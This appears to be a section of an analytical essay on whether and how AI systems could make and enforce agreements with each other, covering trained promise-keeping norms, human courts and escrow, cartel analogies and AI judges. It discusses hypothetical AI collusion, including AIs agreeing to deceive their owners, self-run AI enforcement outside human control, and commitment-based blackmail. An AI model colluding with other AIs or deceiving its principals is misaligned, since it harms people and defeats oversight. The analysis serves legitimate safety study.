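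In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained models on documents explaining the values they were meant to have, before the usual training in how to behave. Two models given the same behavioural training could still adopt different values if they had been trained on different documents. A partner who knew only which behaviour the developer had rewarded therefore could not be sure what either model would do in a new situation.

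The experiments by Kutasov and colleagues give mixed evidence on whether trained norms carry over to new situations. Training models in giving advice changed how they behaved in a different situation, but training them on cases close to the test had little effect outside that test. The models were older, and the most striking result comes from a single test that did not involve promises to other AI systems. A partner with a lot at stake should probably be cautious about relying on trained norms, because it needs them to hold in the rare case where a breach would bring the most gain, and that case may look very little like the training.

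A trained norm can be useful even if AI systems sometimes break it. Suppose one side must deliver first, and gains 50 if the other keeps its promise but loses 200 if it doesn't. Delivering first is worthwhile only if the other side is more than 80 percent likely to keep its promise. If a deposit and a good record bring that chance to 70 percent, training that raises it to 85 percent makes the agreement possible.

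However, owners may not want their AI systems trained to keep agreements. Wyse and colleagues hold that an agent acting for someone must put that person's interests first, and an owner might sometimes prefer to break a promise. Competition could also remove honest systems. Of the models that Tewolde and colleagues tested, only GPT-4o cooperated in about half of its decisions when nothing rewarded cooperation. In the simulation without any cooperation mechanism, more selfish models displaced it.

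The developer could also remove the norm by retraining the system. Popes once released rulers from their treaty oaths in a similar way, and the other party had no say.

### Who would do the enforcing?

People now run the courts, banks and online marketplaces that could enforce agreements between AI systems, and people decide how to train the systems. An agreement between AIs that depends on these institutions therefore needs people to tolerate it. If two AI systems agreed to deceive their owners, no court would award damages for backing out, and no honest escrow agent would hold a deposit for them. Human enforcement would support ordinary trade between AIs but not conspiracies against people. Similarly, under competition law, a member of a price-fixing cartel cannot sue another for selling below the agreed price.

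Some cartels still last for years because their members deal with each other repeatedly and can punish cheats themselves. AI systems might also be able to keep agreements without human courts. In the Diplomacy experiments, the programs punished cheats without outside help. In the experiments by Tewolde and colleagues, repeated games with the same partner produced a good deal of cooperation without a contract or mediator. The researchers warn that such cooperation can turn into collusion at other people's expense.

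But the agents in these experiments depended on people. The researchers gave them fixed identities and an accurate view of every breach, and ensured that no agent could leave the game to escape punishment. AI systems setting up their own institutions would have to provide these conditions themselves, and persuade members to give up resources to punish others. While people control the computers and money that AI systems use, they can probably make such institutions hard to sustain. This advantage would shrink if AIs came to control more resources.

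Salib and Goldstein propose giving AIs legal rights, including the right to own property. An AI with property would have something to lose if it broke an agreement, but it could also reward other AIs for keeping an agreement that people dislike. Salib and Goldstein hope that AIs with rights would also have enforceable legal duties, including duties not to commit violence or fraud. Courts could enforce those duties only if they remained stronger than the AIs that came before them.

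Hammond and colleagues call the ability to make credible commitments "dual-use". Unlike a person, an AI agent might be able to promise believably that it will erase private information after using it. The same ability could make a blackmailer's threat more believable, and an automatic commitment may be impossible to stop if it rests on a mistake. They therefore recommend deciding in advance where AI systems may make binding commitments and keeping people involved when the stakes are high. They also favour shared rules and reputation systems, which they think would help cooperation more than coercion. An agent can acquire a reputation for carrying out threats only if it accepts the losses from carrying them out and escapes punishment afterwards.

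People might also struggle to keep real control of enforcement if AI agents made millions of agreements. No human court could read them all, so AI judges would probably decide most disputes. Wyse and colleagues have already used an AI judge, a Qwen model that was also one of the six players they tested. People could keep the right to overrule such a judge but rarely use it. Hammond and colleagues describe how an automated American missile defence system shot down a British plane during the 2003 invasion of Iraq, killing both people aboard. Its operators had one minute to override it, but they trusted the system.
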